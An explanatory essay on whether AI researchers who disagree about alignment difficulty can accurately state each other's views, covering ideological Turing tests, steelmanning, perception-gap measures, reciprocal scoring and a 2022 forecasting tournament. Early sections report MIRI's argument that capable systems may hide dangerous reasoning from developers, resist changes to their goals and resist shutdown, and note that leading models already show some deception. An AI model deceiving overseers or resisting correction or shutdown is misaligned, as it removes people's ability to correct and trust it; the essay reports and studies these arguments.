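# Can researchers accurately state the views of those who disagree about alignment difficulty?

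## The dispute over alignment difficulty and what it means to state a rival's view

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Companies already work on this with present systems, for instance by training chatbots to refuse to help with crimes, but the training works imperfectly. Researchers disagree about alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to reliably align much more capable systems. Some expect developers who use anything like current methods to fail, with human extinction as the likely result. Others expect the problem to be solved by the kind of testing, redesign and regulation that made air travel safe.

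Each side also says that the other has not understood it. The main dispute may stay open until such systems exist, but people can check this complaint now by asking a researcher to state the opposing view and then asking those who hold that view whether the statement is right.

### The two ends of the dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have studied alignment for two decades, is near the pessimistic end of the dispute. In *The Problem* (2025), its researchers argue that finishing a long task in an unpredictable world takes persistence, so a system good at such tasks will behave as though it has a goal and will work around obstacles. Engineers set up a learning algorithm that adjusts a network until its outputs score well, but they do not directly choose the goals it acquires. No one can yet reliably identify those goals by inspecting the network,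 or give it chosen ones. MIRI's researchers expect the goals to be proxies that happened to correlate with good scores in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat, a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

Harmful goals would then be hard to catch and fix. If developers reject systems whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may select systems whose dangerous reasoning does not show. A system with a goal also has a reason to resist changes to that goal, since a change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. An error with a system smarter than its makers could be fatal, so engineers could not learn from failure and try again as they usually do. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

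Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are near the other end of this dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organizations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as fast as it can. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put such a system in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, and that leading models already show some deception. But they treat this as an engineering problem, since developers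 can look inside the system and use other AI systems to detect deception. They think much of the protection should come from outside the model, through better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure and the institutional controls that already surround big decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think control is feasible without alignment, meaning that a system can be kept from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is not quite the same as thinking alignment is easy. They consider training models to refuse misuse inherently brittle, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from phishing. Their position had changed little by May 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*,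 they accepted that misuse is a real danger and that the transition will not go smoothly by default, but they still preferred spending on society's defenses to restricting what companies may release.

Other researchers fall between these positions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Only about one in ten of those Field invited replied, so the percentages are rough. Field cites two computer scientists as extremes. Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% in 2024, and Yann LeCun put it below 1% in 2023. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover,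 though studies define it in different ways. A 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together under agreed rules, used "concerned" for people who give such a catastrophe a high probability this century and "skeptical" for people who give it a very low one.

### Instrumental convergence

Much of the concerned side's case depends on instrumental convergence, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, more money and nobody able to switch them off. MIRI's researchers rely on this idea when they argue that a capable system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown.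 Pursuing a goal is enough, because the system is less likely to achieve it if switched off.

A person can know the idea of instrumental convergence thoroughly and reject it, as the philosopher David Thorstad does. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that defenders of the idea tend to conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will in fact pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

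Thorstad finds the evidence for the strongest claim thin. Researchers have trained simple agents that learned to hoard keys when they should have used them to open chests. He doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in a system that has learned from most fields of human knowledge and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would infect every living human with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. MIRI's researchers respond to that kind of evidence by arguing that a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values. So the continuing disagreement is not due to ignorance of the argument.

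Few AI researchers know the subject as well as Thorstad does. In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who do not know the term may still be familiar with the idea, since 51% of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

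### What a person can get right or wrong about an opponent

A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. In an argument, a person can be right or wrong about an opponent's conclusion, the reasons for it, how confident the opponent is, and what would change the opponent's mind.

The conclusion is usually the easiest part of a rival's view to state, since people announce it, but mistakes still happen. For example, MIRI's researchers expect that safe methods exist in principle but that the field is nowhere near having them, which can be mistaken for the view that alignment is impossible.

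A rival's reasons are easier to misstate than their conclusions. Suppose a skeptic writes that MIRI's researchers expect extinction because someone will give a superintelligent machine a carelessly worded order and the machine will carry it out to the letter. The skeptic has the conclusion right but attributes it to a failure of outer alignment, the problem of picking the right goal. MIRI's researchers regard that problem as unsolved too, but they think inner alignment, the problem of getting any particular goal into such a system, is more fundamental. In their view, developers do not know how to do this at all. They explicitly reject "be careful what you wish for" as a description of the catastrophe they expect, because developers are so far from being able to make wishes. A skeptic who shows that language models interpret instructions sensibly is therefore answering an argument that MIRI's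 researchers do not rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor open their discussion with an over-literal machine of this kind, the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, though they go on to discuss systems that hide their goals, which is closer to MIRI's worry.

It is easy to misstate a rival's confidence by leaving out a condition or definition. MIRI's figure of 90% is conditional on no aggressive policy response, so a critic who quotes it as an unconditional forecast misstates it. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for catastrophic misalignment, and a hasty reader might take their word "speculative" to mean zero. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear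 war is not speculative in this sense, since more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

Outsiders may well find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute, the hardest part of a rival's position to guess. MIRI's researchers have written that the prospects would be grim even with good tools for reading a network's internal workings, partly because the machinery that could make a system dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work. An outsider might expect such tools to reassure them. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that a leap in capabilities should not shake their view, though outsiders might expect it to, because they think AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities advance fast. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

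Stating a rival's view accurately requires an identifiable rival. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that their critics in AI safety offer no standard argument to respond to. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest to one. Even a fair account of that book could misrepresent what another concerned researcher believes.

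### The ideological Turing test and the steelman

The best-known test of whether someone understands an opponent came from a dispute between two economists. Paul Krugman, a liberal, said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, replied on Econlib (2011) that this could be tested. He adapted Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a judge cannot reliably tell it from a human in conversation. Caplan proposed to enter a chat room with five liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

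He called this an ideological Turing test, and defined passing it as stating opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. The proponents judge the result, so feeling that one has been fair is not enough to pass. The test works badly if they know who the writer is. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried the exercise in public reported that more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded, and attributed this partly to readers knowing the writer's politics and being on guard.

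A steelman is the strongest version of a position that one can build, whether or not its holders believe it. A skeptic who finds MIRI's argument weak might rebuild it as a warning about a company that puts a badly tested agent in charge of a power grid. The new argument may be better, but MIRI's researchers would not recognize it as theirs. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that in most arguments people should aim to pass the ideological Turing test instead. His version ignores jargon and speech patterns and requires only a correct description of beliefs and reasoning. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who found that steelmen of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views.

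Zack Davis took the opposite side in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He holds that people argue to learn about the world, and that someone who repairs a flawed criticism before answering it learns more than someone who recites it faithfully. Davis could not pass the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for believers in extrasensory perception and does not much mind. His view seems reasonable as advice on how to spend one's time, but even a brilliant steelman doesn't show whether a researcher understands a rival's position. The ITT is the relevant check for that, and even Davis values it for confirming that two people are not talking past each other. Some writers admit that they fall short of the test. Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, finds merit in both camps and calls his own summaries of their positions "caricatured".

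### Why accuracy matters, and what most studies measure

If the two sides misdescribe each other, explaining their views might narrow the gap. Psychologists who study political opponents have identified two such errors. False polarization is overestimating how far apart two sides are, and false consensus is overestimating how many others share one's own view or how closely they share it. If each side already describes the other well, more explaining will do little, and the disagreement would have some other cause, perhaps how far people trust arguments about systems that do not exist yet or how they expect companies to behave.

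Field suspects that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises, but Field's experiment only weakly supports this. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read one short passage, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. However, the reading took under five minutes, and a longer explanation might have more effect.

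Most direct measurements of mutual understanding concern forecasts of AI catastrophe, not alignment difficulty alone. Researchers have asked forecasters how likely a catastrophe is and what they think others will answer. Some of these forecasters are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Since nobody will know the true answer for decades, researchers can reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Intersubjective accuracy is how close those predictions come to the other forecasters' actual answers.

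A catastrophe forecast mixes alignment difficulty with a good deal else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad sets out, reaches catastrophe by way of six premises about the world up to 2070:

- Powerful systems that act as agents become possible and affordable.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
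- Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole is powerless.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Only one of Carlsmith's six premises, the one about building aligned systems, concerns alignment difficulty. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of their six probabilities. If two people both give the alignment premise 50%, but one gives each of the other five 90% and the other gives each of them 50%, their overall forecasts are about 30% and under 2%. Each could guess the other's overall forecast exactly and still wrongly believe that they disagree about alignment difficulty.

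## How accuracy about an opponent's view can be measured

Researchers check how well people know an opponent's view in three ways. They can ask people to write the opponent's case and have those who hold the view judge it without knowing who wrote it. They can show someone a summary of their view and ask them to accept or correct it. Or they can ask people to predict how opponents will answer a survey or forecast. Someone may do well at one and badly at another. For example, a person who has seen MIRI's figure of 90% can predict it without knowing about inner alignment.

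### Blind judging of a written case

Two later experiments dropped the live questioning that Caplan proposed on Econlib. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked people on both sides of British disputes over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines for three reasons that someone on the other side might give. People on that other side then rated how much they agreed with each reason. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, sometimes pretending to belong to the other party. Readers then guessed which writers were sincere.

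A vague statement can pass either version of the test. One reader of Experimental History objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and asked how a paragraph is so different. Suppose a skeptic imitates MIRI's researchers by writing that companies are building machines they do not know how to control. MIRI's staff would agree with every word, but they could not tell whether the writer knows why they expect control to fail. Judges who rate their agreement find little to dispute in such a statement, and judges looking for an impostor find no mistakes. A writer who gives detailed reasons has a greater risk of failing, even if they understand the view better.

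A detailed answer doesn't prove understanding either, because people can memorize details. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion (2014), copied a defense of an axiom of Austrian economics from the website of the Mises Institute, a center of that school. He admitted that he had no idea what it meant, but thought a judge might well prefer it to the answer of a sincere believer who had studied the website less. Live questioning should make it harder to pass by memorizing. A judge could ask the supposed MIRI researcher what would follow if tools for reading a network's internal workings improved greatly, and someone reciting stock phrases might guess wrong. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, tried debate as well as writing with 203 people, though their aim was to reduce hostility between opponents.

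People who understand a view can also fail an ideological Turing test because they sound wrong. In Bet On It's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan expected trouble with questions that require a subculture's current vocabulary. He also feared direct requests for arguments, because he thought he would get carried away and forget what real believers take for granted. Brand and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by putting every reason into the first person and cutting the insults that many writers had aimed at the other side before judges saw the reasons.

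Judges also need to rate genuine statements, for comparison. Non-vegans gave vegans' imitations of their reasons an average of 4.46 on a seven-point scale, close to the 4.49 they gave real non-vegans' reasons. They agreed slightly more with the arguments for veganism, at 4.55. Their agreement therefore hardly shows which side an argument is on, let alone whether its author understands that side. One remedy is to show each statement to both camps. If skeptics and concerned researchers would both agree with a statement, it captures little of what divides them, and someone could write it while knowing little about either camp.

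### Asking the person described

Brand and colleagues quote a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted critics to restate a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". In a 2011 comment on Econlib, a reader recalled debates with a similar rule at the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. Each debater stated a position and took questions from the opponent, who then had to restate the position to the debater's satisfaction.

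This method suits a dispute in which people on the same side hold different views, because the person whose view is described judges the description. That person can also correct mistakes. For example, if a skeptic thought MIRI's researchers feared a carelessly worded order, the researchers would say at once that they don't and explain what they fear instead.

But the judge now knows who wrote the summary, and often has to reply to the writer directly. People may accept a mediocre summary because the writer clearly tried, because a correction would look pedantic, or because they want to get on with the argument. Survey researchers call a related problem social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. No one seems to have measured how often people approve an inaccurate summary of their view out of politeness. Hostility could cause the opposite error, if someone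 rejects an accurate summary because its plain wording makes the view look weak. Noahpinion complains that people who invoke the ideological Turing test usually just want an opponent to adopt their terms and premises.

Dennett's rule also requires more than accuracy. A person may wish they had thought of a better argument than the one they hold, so a steelman could pass. A safer question is whether the summary describes what the person believed before reading it. Researchers could also ask the person to judge each sentence in private, and include a summary with a deliberate mistake without saying so. If the person approves that summary too, their approval of the others is weak evidence of accuracy.

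### Predicting an opponent's answers

Predictions avoid much of this, because researchers can compare a number with a number. More in Common's *The Perception Gap* is a simple example. The organization and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,100 Americans what they believed on several issues and what they thought people on the other side believed, and then calculated the difference between the predictions and the real answers. Researchers can summarize such data with two formulas:

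signed error = predicted answer − actual answer

gap ratio = perceived distance between the groups ÷ actual distance between the groups

A positive signed error means that the person guessed too high. A gap ratio above 1 means that the person thinks the groups are further apart than they are, which is called false polarization, and a ratio below 1 means that the person thinks they are closer than they are. Some researchers instead subtract the actual distance from the perceived one. Huang (2023) does this in *Political Perception in a (Falsely) Polarized Era* and distinguishes exaggerated from underestimated polarization.

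The ratio can hide mistakes. If two groups' averages are 3 and 1, and someone guesses 5 and 3, the perceived and actual distances are both 2, so the ratio is a perfect 1 even though both guesses are 2 too high. Errors can also cancel across people. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl point out in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes* that very inaccurate individual guesses can have an accurate average. So it is worth also reporting the typical size of the errors, ignoring their sign.

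Measured accuracy also depends on whose views people are asked to predict. Mother Jones' *Do We Exaggerate Our Political Differences?* (2013) quotes researchers who calculated perceived polarization from people's estimates of the attitudes of "the Republican Party" and "the Democratic Party", but actual polarization from survey respondents' own attitudes. A party's official position may be more extreme than its average voter's. Similarly, someone asked what "AI doomers" believe may describe Yudkowsky's views correctly but score badly against the average view of a large group of worried researchers.

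Even a well-chosen average doesn't show how much a group's members disagree with each other. Dias and colleagues had some Americans guess a single number for the average Democrat and the average Republican on an 11-point scale. Others placed 20 tokens on the scale for each party, one for each imagined member. Depending on the issue, the parties were 5.7 to 6.4 points apart in the single guesses and 4.8 to 5.2 apart in the token placements, while the real distance was 3.0 to 3.7. Both methods give gap ratios above 1, but the ratio is lower with tokens. Dias and colleagues suspect that a quick question brings extreme examples to mind, and people did tend to place their extreme tokens first. People also underestimated the spread of opinion within each party by more than half. Similarly, a skeptic could correctly predict the median forecast of AI experts without realizing that some of those experts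 are also skeptics.

Results also depend on which questions researchers choose. Experimental History objects that researchers tend to pick questions where they expect large misperceptions, and that someone with the opposite bias could probably write just as many papers on how well people know each other. It adds that some wild guesses may only express dislike, and there is a little evidence for this. When Dias and colleagues offered some participants money for accuracy, their guesses about the average party member became less extreme in some cases, though their guesses about the spread did not change.

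### How the scale changes the size of an error

Forecasts of catastrophe raise a further problem because the probabilities are small. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose an expert knows the experts' median and guesses that the superforecasters' median is 1%. This guess is hypothetical, but overestimating is realistic. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of the risk.

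The signed error is 1 − 0.38, or +0.62 percentage points. The gap ratio is the perceived distance (3 − 1 = 2 points) divided by the actual distance (3 − 0.38 = 2.62 points), or 0.76. This expert thinks the groups are somewhat closer together than they are.

The same guess looks worse in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 3% becomes −3.48, 1% becomes −4.60 and 0.38% becomes −5.57.

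| Scale | Actual distance | Perceived distance | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.62 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Log-odds | 2.09 | 1.12 | 0.53 |

The expert has recognized about three quarters of the disagreement in percentage points, but only about half in log-odds, because log-odds depend on the ratio between odds. The superforecasters' median is about 1 in 263, so the expert's guess of 1 in 100 is less than one percentage point too high but overstates their odds by a factor of 2.6.

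Percentage points also make it nearly impossible to detect false polarization among experts about people who give very low forecasts, because no guess can go below zero. An expert who thinks superforecasters put the risk at one in a million is seriously mistaken, but the gap ratio is only 1.15 in percentage points, compared with 4.9 in log-odds. If people have to guess both medians, the direction of the error can also depend on the scale. An expert who guesses 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters has a ratio of 1.53 in percentage points, which is false polarization, but 0.79 in log-odds, which is the opposite.

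The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points make sense for working out the expected number of deaths. Log-odds make more sense for asking how much evidence would bring the groups together, because evidence of a given strength moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. A study that reports only one scale should have chosen it before seeing the data.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose paying for intersubjective accuracy as a "silver standard" beside the gold standard of real outcomes. Reciprocal scoring, the method they favor, has four steps:

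1. The organizers recruit forecasters with good records and randomly divide them into two teams that work separately.
2. Each forecaster submits a number, trying to match the median of the numbers that the other team submits.
3. The organizers square the distance between the forecaster's number and that median, and pay a prize inversely proportional to the result. Someone who misses by three points gets a ninth of what someone who misses by one point gets.
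4. The forecasters learn their scores within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

When forecasters are trying to match each other's answers, it is not obvious that those answers will be accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, and 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, because if all three forecasters give it, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

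Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modeling, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that all three expect anyone who does the work to arrive at the same figure. Then only 500 million can win the prize, so Bob and Charlie have to do the work too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

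The weak point for disputes about AI is the assumption that careful people will arrive at the same figure. Concerned and skeptical researchers have both done a great deal of work and have not converged. A formal model in the paper that introduced the method, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, makes it possible to see what happens then. In the model, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average, with weight π, which grows with the prize. The best number to submit is a weighted average:

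forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If the forecaster has no reason to think the others are biased, their own estimate matches what they expect the others to say, and they do best by answering honestly. But someone who believes the risk is 1% and expects the others to say 5% should submit 3% if the two estimates have equal weight. A bigger prize, meant to encourage effort, would move the answer closer to 5%.

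The 2022 paper warns of this danger, that forecasters may decide the other team is obsessed with a risk and simply mirror the obsession. It proposes using superforecasters, whom others have reason to trust. Forecasters may also ignore good evidence if they think the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams help with this because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about half a percent. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends to agree on a number in advance, and having to explain themselves to teammates makes it harder for forecasters to be lazy.

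The 2021 paper also tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. One group could win prizes for being closest to the real outcomes, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the same prizes by lottery. On a scale where lower numbers are better, the median error was −0.53 for the real-outcomes group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the controls. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also scored how people expressed their uncertainty, the real-outcomes group did slightly better than the panel group.

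So paying people to predict other forecasters' answers can make them about as accurate as paying them to predict events. But the questions covered only the next few weeks, and the superforecasters on the panel were good at them, with a median error of −0.87, so trying to match the panel was close to trying to predict the outcome. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. This was closer to the intended use, but no one can observe what would have happened under policies the government did not adopt.

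Critics can object that the method rewards guessing the crowd's view, and the crowd has been wrong about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI systems later made on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave it 24.6%. A superforecaster who expected that progress, but was paid for matching other superforecasters, would have earned more by not reporting that view. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

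The objection is much weaker when the aim is to find out whether rivals know each other's views. A concerned researcher who thinks skeptics are badly wrong should still write down the number she expects them to give, and the prize rewards her for doing so. Organizers who use the method to get at the truth divide people into teams at random, so that no team has reason to expect another to be biased, but measuring mutual understanding requires asking people about a group that disagrees with them.

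Organizers also need to ask each person for two numbers, a forecast of the event and a prediction of the other group's forecast, and to pay for matching the other group's forecast only on the second. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this pairing, which they call shadowing. If organizers asked for a single number and paid for matching, a skeptic and a concerned researcher who knew each other's views perfectly might each submit the other's forecast. Their answers would still differ, and both would lose the prize.

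## A forecasting tournament in which participants predicted each other's forecasts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast how likely various disasters were and predicted each other's forecasts. Superforecasters, who mostly thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, predicted other people's forecasts better than experts did. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. These results may mean that skeptics understand concerned people better than the reverse, but much of the pattern could also arise if participants assumed that others thought as they did.

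### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Accounts of it sometimes swap the two numbers. Rose Hadshar, in an overview she wrote with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the institute's 2023 report on the tournament with the 2025 journal paper, quotes the paper's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who finished all four stages. A reader of the 2023 report put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which also fits only if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started. According to the 2023 report, 32 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

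Participants first submitted forecasts on their own. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, as Clancy (2023) describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only in the later stages. Participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute has since counted 172 questions, probably because many of the 59 covered several dates.

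For events after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. They also offered prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to share their best arguments.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organizers recalled spending about six months on definitions. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers a scenario in which AI permanently takes control of the world but lets most people live, which many concerned researchers would call an existential catastrophe.

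### The gap between the forecasts

Hadshar reports these median forecasts of AI risk, with the number of people who answered in brackets:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

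The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. Months of discussion hardly changed these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

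The forecasts depended on much besides alignment difficulty. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, the central questions were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Whether it would be misaligned was secondary. Some participants argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, because millions live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Someone who accepts that argument could agree with MIRI's researchers about alignment difficulty and still put the chance of extinction far below 1%. Participants who forecast high risk from AI also tended to forecast high risk from pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

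The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or had changed the world just as profoundly. On that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The organizers worded the two questions slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

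A participant could give a low forecast and still think AI was important. The organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, and both groups gave AI the largest share. An expert could have predicted the superforecasters' 0.38% exactly but wrongly concluded that they thought work on AI risk was a waste of money, and the reciprocal scores would not have revealed the mistake.

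### Who predicted whom

Participants predicted the forecasts of both superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters scored better overall, but Hadshar reports that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They predicted experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did.

This counts against the idea that superforecasters gave low forecasts because they had no idea what experts believed. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which would help them predict their own group. The experts came from several fields, and a specialist in nuclear weapons has no special insight into what AI researchers think. If experts were bad at predicting each other, superforecasters could have matched them without predicting experts well. The comparison also covers the tournament's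 long-run questions in general, so it does not show how well people predicted forecasts about AI specifically.

Karger and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of that risk would be. This is closer to false consensus than to false polarization.

The size of the error determines how serious this misunderstanding is. Suppose a participant puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20% and guesses that the superforecasters' median is 2%, when it is 0.38%. Her guess is about five times too high, but she still recognizes that they consider the risk far smaller than she does. If she guesses 15%, she misses most of the disagreement. Careless guesses about a figure this low will also tend to average too high, because no guess can go below zero.

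The institute also found that people who predicted others well gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. Hadshar compares all participants with the fifth who had the best reciprocal scores:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
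| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts were much less worried than their colleagues. Their median forecast for extinction was even lower than that of superforecasters as a whole. But that median comes from only five forecasts, and a different handful of experts might have given a very different number. The result is therefore weak evidence that people who understand both sides tend to agree with the skeptics.

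### Why a low forecast helps the score

A participant can also score well without knowing anything about other people. Suppose three participants predict the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% and 3%. Lena thinks the risk is 0.3%, Omar thinks it is 10%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. Ruth also thinks it is 10%, but she knows that experts are less worried than she is and superforecasters are less worried still. The table shows the sum of each person's squared errors for the two groups, so lower is better.

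| Participant | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for experts | Error in percentage points, squared | Error in log-odds, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Omar | 10% | 10% | 141.5 | 13.0 |
| Ruth | 2% | 6% | 11.6 | 3.3 |

Lena and Omar know equally little about other people, and both assume everyone else shares their view, but Omar's error is about 19 times as large in percentage points. Lena does well because both groups gave low forecasts. She even beats Ruth on this measure, although Ruth knows that experts worry more than superforecasters and Lena doesn't. Ruth comes first when errors are measured in log-odds, because Lena's guess for the experts is too low by a factor of ten.

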